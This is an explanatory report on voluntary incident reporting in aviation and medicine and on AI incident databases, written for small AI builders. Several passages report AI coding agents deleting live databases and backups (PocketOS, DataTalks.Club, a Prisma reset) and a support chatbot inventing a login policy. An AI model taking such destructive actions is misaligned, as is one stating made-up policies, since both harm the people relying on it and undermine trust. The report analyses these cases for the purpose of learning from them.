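Many airline employees can also report to their airline through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), and a committee reviews each report. The committee consists of the airline, the FAA and typically the labour union, according to AIR, a research organisation. *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)*, a reference article, explains that if the committee accepts a report, the employee is exempt from enforcement action but may have to take extra training. Since 2018, American law has presumed that an employee's report qualifies. Unlike NASA's analysts, the committee can look for causes and recommend changes at the airline.

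These workplace programmes now send reports to ASRS. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing about the burden of its forms, NASA planned for up to 126,000 ASRS reports a year. It expected airline partners to forward 107,100 of them, or 85%, and individuals to submit the other 18,900 or so directly. A typical report today therefore starts as a form in an airline's own system.

ASRS works well as a supplement because the NTSB covers the most serious events, whether or not anyone wants to report them, and airlines deal with their own staff and procedures. ASRS can therefore concentrate on passing warnings between companies and hearing from people who have no workplace reporting programme. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends a similar split for AI, with mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary ones for the rest.

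### How much goes unreported

NASA doesn't know what share of events it hears about. It receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft leaving their assigned altitude, and it warns that these could be more than half of all cases or only a small fraction. Some people have never heard of ASRS, and others are less willing to file. A cluster of near collisions in one area may only mean that the pilots there know the system better. NASA therefore tells users of its data that the number of reports shows only the minimum number of times a problem occurred. NASA also doesn't investigate whether the accounts are true.

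Changes in how people report can affect the number of reports more than changes in safety do. Around 2010, air traffic controllers got a reporting programme of their own, and their reports rose from about 1% of ASRS's yearly intake to about 10%, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The rise was presumably due mostly to the new programme rather than to controllers making more mistakes.

A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a joint ASAP for its members, and reports to it declined in 2025. The foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* treats the decline as an encouraging sign that safety measures are working, but adds that the foundation will watch for "Reporting Fatigue". Earlier that year, the foundation had cautioned that employees might simply be taking part less, according to the aviation news service AIN (2025). The National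 Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that researchers need a random sample of flights or pilots to find out how often something happens.

People report aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife to a separate FAA database, mostly voluntarily. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a 2015 study by Richard Dolbeer, a wildlife expert, who estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of strikes on commercial aircraft. Most of the reports came from one central system, and at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources.

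Avionics Today (2015) gives a much lower figure from a report that Dolbeer wrote for the FAA the same year, 47% of strikes from 2009 to 2013, up from 42% in the previous five years. The 91% and 47% figures may cover different groups of strikes, such as commercial flights in one and all flights in the other. Any such estimate also depends heavily on independent evidence of how many strikes took place. Without Dolbeer's calculation, it is safer to treat 91% as the top of a range than as an established rate.

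Dolbeer still concluded that the FAA did not need to make reporting mandatory, because it already received enough reports to follow national trends. Reported strikes rose from 1,851 in 1990 to 11,399 in 2013, while those that damaged the aircraft fell from 764 in 2000 to 605 in 2013 (AIN, 2015). But a bird strike often leaves a dent or a carcass and is rarely the pilot's fault, so even a 91% reporting rate for bird strikes would be weak evidence of how many pilots report their own errors.

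### Would it work for small AI builders?

Pilots can't work without a certificate, so a promise not to suspend it is valuable to them. A person who builds a customer support chatbot generally needs no licence and is more likely to fear losing customers, being sued or having the model provider close their account. A waiver like the FAA's would prevent none of these.

Drone reports suggest that a licence matters less than this implies. NASA's *UAS Safety Reporting* page invites reports from hobbyists as well as companies, including reports of software and automation faults. Of the 50 records in NASA's drone set, 9 came from recreational flyers. Another 18 came from pilots of ordinary aircraft who had met a drone, or what looked like one, and most of them probably had no violation to excuse. NASA picks these records for relevance, so the proportions prove little, but some people clearly report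 without a career at stake. The hobbyists could still face a fine, though. NASA expects it would lose a significant amount of data if the legal protections ended, but it doesn't measure how much.

AI also lacks a single regulator that can grant immunity. The FAA can waive its own penalties, but authority over AI products in the United States is spread across several agencies. Gailmard and colleagues list the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Trade Commission and the road safety regulator among those that already have powers over unsafe or deceptive technology. A waiver from one would not bind the others or prevent a customer from suing. No agency could create a wider protection alone, but Congress could, as it has for some safety reports in medicine.

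ASRS also protects individuals, and NASA states that it receives reports from individuals, not businesses. In a two-person company, one founder's admission is in effect the company's. The FAA's voluntary disclosure programme for companies is a closer model for this case. Under *AC 120-66C* (2020), the FAA forgoes enforcement when a company finds its own violation, discloses it and promptly corrects it. However, the company has to identify itself to the regulator, so it gives up the anonymity that ASRS offers.

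A shared vocabulary would be easier to create. Pilots and controllers learn the same terms in training, and NASA's analysts have decades of practice in coding them. AI builders have no common training, and the existing schemes for classifying AI incidents are inconsistent with each other. But builders could use a short form to record which model and version the product used and what the system had permission to do. NASA's experience suggests publishing the AI model's name from the start. Until 1995, NASA removed the make and model of aircraft from its records, which must have made it harder for pilots who flew the same type to recognise a problem they shared.

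Aviation also has a small number of aircraft types, so a warning about one type is useful to everyone who flies it. AI products vary more, because each builder combines its own instructions, tools and data. Gailmard and colleagues cite the number and diversity of downstream developers as a reason why they are hard to regulate. Many of these products still share the same few models and hosts, so a warning about one of those could help many builders. PocketOS's three suppliers, for example, all had many other customers. If an earlier Railway customer had reported that a deletion through the API took effect immediately, an alert to Railway would have looked much like NASA's alert about the charts, with a specific hazard and a recipient clearly responsible for fixing it. An alert that a model tends to guess would be harder to act on and would go out of date sooner, because providers replace their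 models far more often than airlines replace their aircraft.

Hiding the reporter's identity is harder for small developers than for pilots. Thousands of airline pilots could have made the same error on the same type of aircraft, but a small developer may sell the only product of its kind. If an analyst removes every detail that identifies the developer, the report may lose facts that other developers need.

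A pilot often knows when the aircraft has left its assigned altitude, and a controller may notice too, but a builder may never learn that its chatbot has invented a policy. A reporting system for AI would therefore need reports from customers, hosting companies and the model provider's staff, and it would have to match their accounts of the same event, as NASA's analysts do. It would not help a customer who wants compensation. Hooey says explicitly that ASRS is not an accountability system, and builders have no counterpart to the NTSB to investigate the worst cases.

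NASA's similar system for railways is a more realistic guide to how an AI version might begin. NASA expects about 4,000 railway reports a year and puts the contract cost at roughly $3 million each for the railway and aviation systems, or about $750 per railway report and $24 per aviation report. The rail regulator and the participating railways also sign agreements that can protect workers from discipline by their employer, which the FAA's waiver does not do. Model providers could similarly agree by contract not to close the account of a builder who promptly reports an honest mistake. That would remove one of the builder's fears without waiting for Congress, although an injured customer could still sue.

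## What has voluntary reporting achieved in medicine?

Medicine borrowed incident reporting from aviation and has since collected far more reports than aviation. Some hospitals have used the reports to improve care, but there is little sign that the national systems have made patients safer overall. In two American reviews, hospitals' own systems missed at least half of the harm reviewers found in patients' records.

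Medicine's experience with voluntary reporting is also useful because hospitals now buy AI tools. A hospital can see what happened to the patient but not why the tool behaved as it did, and a small developer who builds on another company's model is in roughly the same position.

### Privileged reports in the United States

American hospitals can report to a Patient Safety Organization (PSO), a type of body that Congress created in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. According to HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the inspector general of the US health department, a hospital contracts with a PSO and sends it accounts and analyses of things that went wrong. The PSO looks for causes and suggests improvements. A PSO may be private or public but can't be a regulator or a health insurer.

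In return, the hospital gets a legal privilege. Material that it prepares for the PSO and sends there becomes "patient safety work product". With limited exceptions, nobody can obtain it by subpoena or demand it in a lawsuit. The privilege doesn't cover medical records, bills or other original documents. An injured patient can still use those to prove what happened, but can't get the hospital's analysis of why. The FAA's waiver doesn't give pilots this protection in court.

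The Act was also meant to help the country learn from safety incidents. PSOs can send their data to a Network of Patient Safety Databases, which accepts reports of incidents, near misses and unsafe conditions. They must use the Common Formats, a set of definitions and forms from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The forms cover the event, its effect on the patient and the contributing factors, with extra questions for common or especially harmful types of event. A contractor removes identifying details before AHRQ sees the data.

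Very little data reaches the national network. Of 44 patient safety organizations (PSOs) that worked with hospitals, 23 used some version of the Common Formats, and only 3 sent data to the network in 2022. The network received 200,110 reports that year, while one PSO told the inspector general that it alone collects 500,000 a year.

Part of the explanation is that converting reports into the Common Formats takes work, and PSOs get back only broad trends that are of little use to a hospital. Even the PSOs that use the formats often alter them, so their data may not be comparable. Hospitals also distrust the privilege. Some state courts interpret it narrowly, state inspectors have asked for protected documents, and some hospitals fear that the health department would punish them for what they share. Experts at a patient safety group worried instead that a hospital could report an event to its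 PSO purely to hide it from the patient's family.

These explanations come from interviews with five PSOs, four hospitals and a few experts, so they don't show how common each problem is. The inspector general's earlier review, in 2019, was more favourable. It found that over half of acute care hospitals worked with a PSO and nearly all of those considered it valuable, though about a quarter were troubled by uncertainty over the legal protections. The privilege seems to have helped hospitals talk to an adviser of their choice, but it hasn't persuaded them to share more widely. AHRQ has since clarified how the network protects data, and in March 2026 HHS OIG closed that recommendation as implemented. Its recommendation to align the programme with other safety work, including a common definition of harm, was still open.

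### A hundred thousand reports a month in England

England instead built a single national system, the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS), which opened in 2003 and also covered Wales. According to *Patient Safety Incidents Involving Sick Children in Primary Care*, staff usually reported to their own organisation, which anonymised the reports and forwarded them in batches. The form had fixed fields, such as the date, place and severity of harm, and three open questions about what happened, why the reporter thought it happened, and how it could have been prevented.

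From 2010, organisations had to forward their reports, according to *Harms from discharge to primary care*, but they could forward only what their staff had chosen to write down. The NRLS received about 100,000 reports a month, roughly ten times as many as NASA's aviation system receives now.

Small organisations contributed very little. *Is the future of general practice safe for patients?* gives a total of 8,383 incidents reported from general practices in the year to September 2017, about one per practice. Primary care staff in London told interviewers that they lacked time to report incidents and saw little benefit in it. A general practice is a better comparison for a small developer than a hospital, because it usually has no safety department and the person who would write the report is busy doing the work.

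The number of reports also became a measure of performance. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) notes that government regulators used NRLS data to assess hospitals. A hospital can then look more dangerous than others because its staff report more freely. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that few systems succeed at both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs.

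The NHS switched off the NRLS in 2024 and replaced it with Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE). Staff can also use LFPSE to record care that went well, and a practice without its own reporting software can enter events on a web page. The web page removes one obstacle for small organisations, but their staff still need time and a reason to report.

### How much harm the hospitals missed

NASA can't tell what share of aviation errors are reported to it, but the American inspector general found a way to measure this for hospitals. Reviewers read the medical records of a nationally representative sample of Medicare patients (mostly people over 65) and identified every case in which care had harmed the patient. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their own reporting systems had recorded those cases. This method works because a medical record exists whether or not anyone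 files an incident report.

HHS OIG published the first results in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) and a follow-up in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025).

| | 2012 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| When the patients left hospital | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Harm events traced | 293 | 266 |
| How the inspector general checked | Collected the hospitals' incident reports | Surveyed the hospitals |
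| What counted as a record | An incident report | An incident report or an entry in another surveillance system |
| Recorded | 14% | 35% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |
| Missed | 86% | 49% |

Hospitals probably missed fewer events by the second review, but the fall from 86% to 49% may overstate the improvement. The second review counted more kinds of record and relied on hospitals' answers to a survey conducted about five years after the events. Hospitals could confirm a record for only 94 of the 266 events. If none of the unclear cases had a record, hospitals missed about 65%.

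Both reviews counted harm from care, not errors. Reviewers judged that better care could have prevented 43% of the harm in the 2018 sample. So the figures can't show what share of their mistakes the hospitals missed.

Hospitals attributed missing reports more to staff not seeing the events as reportable than to fear of punishment. In the 2012 review, administrators said that staff had not considered 62% of all the events reportable, and that another 25% were of a kind staff normally reported but for some reason hadn't. In the later study, staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). Administrators may have preferred this explanation to admitting that their staff were afraid. But if it is even roughly right, a promise of immunity or confidentiality would have brought in only some of the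 missing reports, because a nurse who considers an infection a normal complication wouldn't think to report it.

Hospitals have also failed to report events when they were legally required to. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) compared the 94 harm events that hospitals had recorded with the reporting rules of states and CMS, which administers Medicare. Hospitals should have reported 15 of them to an outside body but reported only 5. In one unreported case, a patient died after waiting five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue, and the hospital's staff couldn't confirm whether anyone had told the state. In other cases, staff had misunderstood the reporting criteria. Fifteen events is a small sample, but earlier figures were worse, with hospitals reporting only 3 of the 35 events they should have.

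Recording an event also didn't guarantee change. The 2012 review found 40 events with an incident report. Hospitals investigated 28 of them and changed a policy after 5.

### Collecting instead of investigating

Carl Macrae, then a psychologist at Oxford, argued in 2015 that medicine had copied the wrong part of aviation, building the forms and databases without the investigators. People in patient safety often used the example of an "orange wire". If a mechanic finds a defective wire in one aircraft, the whole industry quickly checks every aircraft of that type. Macrae pointed out that reporting the wire is the smallest part of this process, which works because airlines and national investigators have spent decades learning how to examine such a warning, decide what it means and get the right people to act.

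In his view, an incident report should be short, because early accounts are often wrong and the report is only meant to flag a question for investigation. Asking for more detail, or sorting reports into finer categories, puts effort into the wrong stage. Asking for more reports can make things worse. Patient falls made up about a fifth of the incidents in the NRLS, and hospitals would have learned very little from another thousand reports of ordinary falls. When a hospital keeps sending in the same kind of report, its reporting works but it is learning too little from the incidents.

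Charles Billings, who helped to found NASA's aviation reporting system, complained that too many people expected solutions to appear "simply from the act of collecting incidents" (quoted in Vincent, 2007, *Incident reporting and patient safety*).

The main reply is that the reports are valuable and hospitals have neglected to read them. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* (Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh, 2018) describes an analysis of more than 60,000 reports from primary care. Researchers coded the free-text answers for what happened and what contributed to it, then looked for recurring combinations. One Welsh organisation used the method on errors with anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. The resulting project reduced delayed discharges and complications, and helped to prompt a change in the Welsh rules. Another analysis found that about a third of safety-related hospital deaths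 in England involved poor management of patients who were getting worse, a pattern no single hospital could have seen as clearly from its own cases.

Carson-Stevens and colleagues give no figures for the Welsh improvement. Their best-tested example is PINCER, a programme in which pharmacists used software to find risky prescriptions in general practices. It reduced medication errors in a randomised trial. But they trace PINCER to "descriptive and qualitative work" in general, so it is weak evidence for incident reports specifically.

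Carson-Stevens and colleagues agree with Macrae that medicine collects too much data and does too little with it, and that few reliable methods exist for turning the lessons into lasting reductions in risk. In his *Author response* (2015) to an earlier letter from the same research group, Macrae accepted that advanced analysis can produce valuable insights and help to choose what to investigate. They still disagree about how to spend additional money. Macrae would spend it on investigators and on the people who have to change how they work, while his critics would spend more of it on analysts.

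Macrae's argument better describes what went wrong. The NRLS received plenty of reports, but *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* finds a lack of evidence from long-term studies that care became safer. Investigations can be poor too, however. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (2025), a third of investigators' recommendations were to review a policy or educate staff. Many of these would probably be rejected under Google's workbook as impossible to verify.

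### When the medical device contains AI

For medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts the main reporting duty on the manufacturer. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause one if they happened again. Importers also have reporting duties. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Individual doctors and patients may report voluntarily, an arrangement that Gailmard and colleagues offer as a model for AI. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

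This arrangement suits cases where one party sees the harm and another understands the mechanism. The hospital describes what happened, and the manufacturer has to investigate. But *Analysis of health care professionals' incident reports on medical devices in Croatia* cites several studies in which clinicians' reports were poor. Clinicians often had no time or expected nothing to improve, and some feared a report would expose their own mistake in using the device.

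Reports about AI devices contain even less information on the most important point, whether the AI contributed to the problem. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 MAUDE reports on devices that use AI. They judged that 108, or 25%, were potentially related to the AI. Another 148, or about 35%, contained too little information to tell. A scanner with an AI component can fail because of a bad prediction or a bad cable, and readers often can't tell which from the report.

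In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined the whole chain from data to decision in 266 events from the database, up to October 2021. They traced 82% to the data going into the device, such as a poor image. Only 7% came from the way people used the device, but those were about four times as likely to cause harm. These proportions cover only what people reported. The database probably understates errors in the AI's output, because a plausible but wrong result may pass as an ordinary misdiagnosis, while a failed scan is easy to notice.

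MAUDE is also poorly suited to detecting harm that builds up gradually. Babic, Cohen and colleagues point out in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) that an AI device can become less accurate as its patients differ more from those in its training data. Each report covers one event, which may not look unusual by itself. People can detect a rising error rate only by comparing many results, including the correct ones, which nobody reports.

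Lyell and colleagues' data end before hospitals were widely using chatbots and AI note-takers. Many of those products don't count as medical devices, so their makers have no duty to report to MAUDE.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance covering this wider group of tools with the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies. It recommends that hospitals report AI safety events voluntarily and confidentially, without details that identify the patient or the hospital, and suggests existing channels such as patient safety organizations (PSOs). Hospitals do not have to follow the guidance to be accredited.

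A hospital that wants to follow this advice in 2026 can therefore send an AI error or near miss to its PSO under the same privilege as any other event, and the Common Formats already have a section for devices that includes health software. But so few PSOs send data to the national network that hospitals with the same faulty tool could easily report to different PSOs without anyone connecting the cases. And while the FDA's rules involve the manufacturer, a report to a PSO can stay between the hospital and the PSO, which may know no more about the model than the hospital does. The privilege belongs to healthcare providers, so a start-up that sells the tool can't claim it for its own account of the same event.

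### What a small builder can take from this

The inspector general's method is the easiest part of this for a builder to copy. Complaints to a chatbot's owner are like incident reports, since they arrive only if someone notices a problem and writes in, and the activity log is like the medical record. Suppose a builder reads 400 randomly chosen conversations and finds 8 in which the chatbot invented a policy, but only 1 of those 8 customers complained. The estimate that complaints catch one case in eight would be very rough with numbers this small, but it would give the builder reason not to treat a lack of complaints as proof that the product works.

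Someone has to decide beforehand what the reader should look for. Hospital staff missed harm mainly because they didn't recognise it as reportable, and a builder who considers invented answers normal for language models will miss harm in the same way. A short list of specific events would help more than an instruction to report anything unsafe. For a support chatbot, the list might include an invented policy, an unauthorised refund and one customer's data appearing in another's conversation. Macrae also favoured specific criteria, with a final catch-all category for surprises.

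Customers should also be able to add to the incident record. Most of the patient safety organizations (PSOs) the inspector general interviewed don't accept reports from patients, partly because they aren't sure the legal privilege would cover those reports. But *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an emergency department study in which patients and families identified incidents that staff had not reported. Cursor's users likewise knew about the false login policy before Anysphere said anything.

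After reporting a problem, a builder usually can't count on the same follow-up as a hospital. A hospital that reports a serious injury from a medical device can expect the manufacturer to investigate, because the law requires it. A builder who tells a model provider about an invented policy usually has no contractual right to an investigation, and the provider may treat the report as an ordinary support ticket. If the cause lies in the model, a better form or a larger database won't reveal it unless the provider agrees to investigate.

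## What do AI incident databases record about small builders, and what do they miss?

A builder whose model provider won't investigate a fault can still look for other people who have had the same problem. Several collections of AI incidents and flaws exist partly for this purpose. The main public databases get most of their entries from the news, so a failure at a five-person company usually appears only if a journalist wrote about it.

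### From news story to database entry

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a public document about an event, and human editors decide whether to include the event by answering five questions from Atherton and McGregor's guide: whether there was a specific event, whether there is an identifiable AI system, whether that system helped to cause the event, whether there was harm or a credible near harm, and whether the evidence is good enough. To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

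An accepted event gets a numbered record with a date, a description of about 500 characters, and lists of the developers, deployers, harmed parties and systems involved. Later articles about the same event go into that record.

Atherton and McGregor prefer primary documents, such as a court filing or a company's own disclosure, and accept a firsthand social media post if it is the only direct evidence. A builder's public post-incident report would therefore make a good source. But McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) acknowledged in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that most of the database's reports came from the popular press.

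The AI Incident Database also relies on very few people. Its *About* page names two incident editors and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents. The next named contributor has 93. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that the database probably overrepresents wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. It may underrepresent harm inside private organisations, and they caution that a sector with no records may still have had incidents.

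The OECD automates most of this work in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the process starts with Event Registry, a service that reads more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. Language models do the rest:

1. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, throws out groups that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the others into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
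2. The same two models classify each article, and the entry takes the most common label.
3. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and labels from three articles, chosen from highly ranked outlets.
4. The same model compares the summary with the ten most similar ones already in AIM, to avoid listing an event twice.

The OECD may have switched to newer models since. Its description gives two different averages for the number of incidents and hazards per day, 10 and 30. The OECD doesn't verify what the articles say. A builder can't yet submit anything to AIM directly, though the OECD is developing a way to do so.

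The AIAAIC Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on AI's reputational risks and later became an open, public-interest collection, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) note in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the repository and AIM both index public reports similar to AIID's, but by different methods. A builder who stays out of the news is therefore likely to be absent from all three.

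### Flaws and private reports

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), another nonprofit project, collects flaws instead of incidents. It used to distinguish between a "vulnerability", which was a general way for a system to fail, and a "report", which documented one example of it. AVID's documentation illustrates this with gender bias in an early language model, a vulnerability with two reports that measured it in different settings.

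*What's New in AVID* (Majumdar) describes a version of the database rebuilt for general-purpose AI, which covers models, developer tools, finished applications and agents. The release added 277 reports, many of them from automated attacks on language models or from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard public list of software security flaws. For now AVID accepts only reports, because people working on AI security haven't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

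A builder can use AVID to check a component before installing it. Its new reports include a way to bypass the access controls in Lunary, a software product. AVID is less likely to help with an agent that deletes things based on a guess, unless somebody has tested for that and submitted the result. Almost all of AVID's early contributors disliked the long submission form, so it made submitting easier with a new tool that drafts a report from a single web address.

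MITRE, the American nonprofit that operates the CVE list, runs a reporting system closer to NASA's for aviation. AI Incident Sharing, launched in October 2024, accepts reports of attacks and accidents from anyone (MITRE, 2024). MITRE passes anonymised data to a "community of trusted contributors" and considers each submitter's organisation for membership. The records use a standard format for exchanging information about cyber threats, and cover the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected.

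MITRE's collection is the only one of these designed to accept incidents that the builder would never publish. However, it includes a field for the attacker, which suits a break-in better than a chatbot that invents a refund policy. The collaborators that MITRE named at the launch were mostly large companies and security firms, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and CrowdStrike. MITRE (2025) planned to speed up the sharing. Because the data goes to members, outsiders can't check how many small builders have contributed.

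### What a language model can label

MIT's AI Incident Tracker labels AIID's reports but adds no new incidents. A language model reads the reports and classifies each incident by the severity of its harm, its cause, the general and specific type of risk, and its risk level under the EU AI Act. These labels make trends easier to follow if they are accurate.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test of that condition. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified 10 incidents, then discussed their differences and reached a consensus. MIT compared eight language models' classifications with that consensus and used the reviewers' initial agreement as the human baseline.

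The reviewers often disagreed. MIT measured their agreement on the two ordered scales using a score where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Larger disagreements lowered the score more. The reviewers scored 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the EU risk level. Several models matched or beat the human baseline on severity, cause and general type of risk without any changes to their instructions. On the specific type of risk, the models that fell short missed the baseline by about one incident.

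The EU risk level was much harder for the models to assign. Four of the eight scored below zero, which is worse than chance. MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on every scale. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same label in 94% of repeated runs on average, compared with 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the least consistent.

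The results are encouraging, but the test was very small. MIT revised the instructions using the same 10 incidents it then scored them on, so the final result probably overstates the model's performance. MIT plans a larger study with some incidents held back.

The human baseline is also easier to beat than it sounds. Suppose two reviewers agree on 7 incidents out of 10 and settle each of the other 3 by adopting one reviewer's label. On average, each reviewer then matches the consensus on 8.5 incidents. But the baseline is the 7 on which they initially agreed, so a model that matches the consensus on 7 incidents meets the baseline while doing worse than the average reviewer.

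More importantly for a small builder, MIT told the reviewers to use only the reports in AIID. The pilot therefore measured whether a model's labels match those an expert would assign from the same press coverage. If every article about an incident gives the wrong cause, the model's label can match the experts' and still be wrong.

### PocketOS in two databases

AIID and AIM both have entries for the PocketOS deletion, so they can be compared directly.

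| | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 April 2026 | None in the summary |
| Companies and systems | Anysphere, Cursor and Anthropic as developers; PocketOS and its founder as deployers; Claude Opus 4.6 and Railway's API among the systems | PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6; no mention of Railway |
| Industry | Car rental, in the description | Real estate; IT infrastructure and hosting |
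| Harm | Deleted database and backups; disruption to PocketOS and its customers | "Significant data loss", a 30-hour outage, economic and reputational harm |
| Cause | An agent with a "broadly scoped" token | An agent "misinterpreting a routine task" |
| Recovery | Railway helped to recover the data and patched its safeguards | Not mentioned |
| Activity logs | None | None |

The AI Incident Database (AIID) entry is better on almost every row. Its editor even got the date of the deletion right when one of the entry's three articles didn't. That article gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April 2026 was a Saturday.

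AIM's mistakes are the kind an automated process would make. The summary describes PocketOS as a "rental management platform", which sounds like a business that manages flats. This may be why the OECD's entry lists it under real estate. A car rental company searching AIM for failures in its own industry could easily miss the case.

Timing probably explains why the summary omits the recovery. AIM generates its summary when it adds an event, and it processes events that are between one and four days old. Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, two days after the deletion. If the model wrote the summary from the first wave of articles, it had no information about the recovery. Articles that appear after the four days are likely to become a separate event, so they wouldn't correct the original entry either. This weakness is especially serious for small companies, whose stories tend to get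 a burst of coverage and little follow-up.

Neither entry does much to help an engineer prevent a repeat. The AI Incident Database's entry has machine-assigned labels from MIT's classification, which give the type of risk as "lack of capability or robustness" and the main cause as "AI". These labels have no category for the host's instant deletion or the token in an unrelated file. The attached articles explain both, but someone who filters the database by cause can't find them. The page also lists three similar incidents, chosen by comparing their text: a badly balanced video game, a security robot that fell into a fountain and a 2016 theft of cryptocurrency.

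Missing logs are harder to fix. Paeth and colleagues distinguish between facts that an editor can't get and facts that nobody can get any more, for example because the system kept no adequate log. One of the classification schemes for AIID deals with this by marking each technical cause as known or merely possible, but by 2024 the scheme covered only 188 of more than 750 incidents.

### A spot check of five cases

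PocketOS is an unusually easy case for a database to find because the story got 6.5 million views on X, according to Notebookcheck. The table below adds four other failures from 2025 and 2026, each involving a coding agent or a product built on someone else's model. "Not established" means the database may or may not have an entry.

| Incident | How it became public | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
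| Cursor's support bot invents a login policy, April 2025 | Users' posts | Yes | Not established |
| Claude Code deletes DataTalks.Club's live systems, reported March 2026 | Founder's account | Not established | Yes |
| Cursor's agent deletes PocketOS's database, April 2026 | Founder's post | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 resets a personal project's database, July 2026 | Reddit post | Not established | Not established |
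| Claude Code deletes 48,218 files, September 2026 | Reddit post, later deleted | Not established | Not established |

The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) records an incident at DataTalks.Club. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was moving a website to a new server when an AI coding agent ran commands in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems. The commands deleted the live systems and the backups.

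At least three of the five cases are in one of the two databases, but only PocketOS is known to be in both. Even if both databases had all five, this would be weak evidence about small builders in general. The databases draw on the news, and all five cases had already reached the press, so this sample overstates their coverage. A fairer test would use a sample from another source, perhaps the activity logs of randomly chosen builders or a hosting company's records of customers who asked it to restore deleted data.

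The last two cases show how easily an incident could have gone unrecorded. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* bases its account of the September deletion on a Reddit post that the developer has since removed. If the developer had removed it a few days earlier, there might have been no article and nothing for an editor to find.

The July case better shows what other developers lose. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), explains that a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent was using a tool called Prisma to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma makes this comparison in a "shadow" database, which it wipes first, and the agent gave it the live database's address as the shadow database. The reset affected all 22 tables, though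 backups and other sources saved much of the content.

That explanation is useful to anyone who lets an agent use Prisma. They could block the option that sets the shadow database's address, or give the agent a login that can't wipe anything. But this was a hobby project with almost no customers, and most of the data was recoverable, so journalists might never have covered the case if the agent hadn't written such a quotable apology.

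### Estimating what both lists miss

Nobody has a complete list of AI incidents, but researchers can sometimes estimate the total from two incomplete lists. The method comes from counting animals. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If two thirds of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about two thirds of all the fish.

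For incidents, let n1 be the number on the first list, n2 the number on the second and m the number on both. The estimated total is:

N = n1 × n2 / m

In an invented example, one list has 40 incidents, another has 30, and 20 are on both. The first list therefore has two thirds of the second list's incidents. If it also has two thirds of all incidents, the total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different incidents, so about 10 are on neither.

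This works only if being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other, and every incident has some chance of being listed. Lists that depend on the same news coverage meet neither condition.

Suppose that 200 incidents happened and 60 of them reached the news. The first list picks up two thirds of those 60, and the second independently picks up half. The lists again have 40 and 30 incidents, with about 20 in common, so the formula again gives 60. But this time 60 is only the number that reached the news. The other 140 could not appear on either list, so the overlap provides no evidence of them.

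Real lists would probably produce an estimate even lower than 60, because a big story is more likely to end up on both. Suppose 20 of the 60 incidents were so widely reported that both lists included them. Of the remaining 40, the first list has 20 and the second has 10, with 5 in common. The lists still have 40 and 30 incidents, but they now share 25, so the estimate drops to 48.

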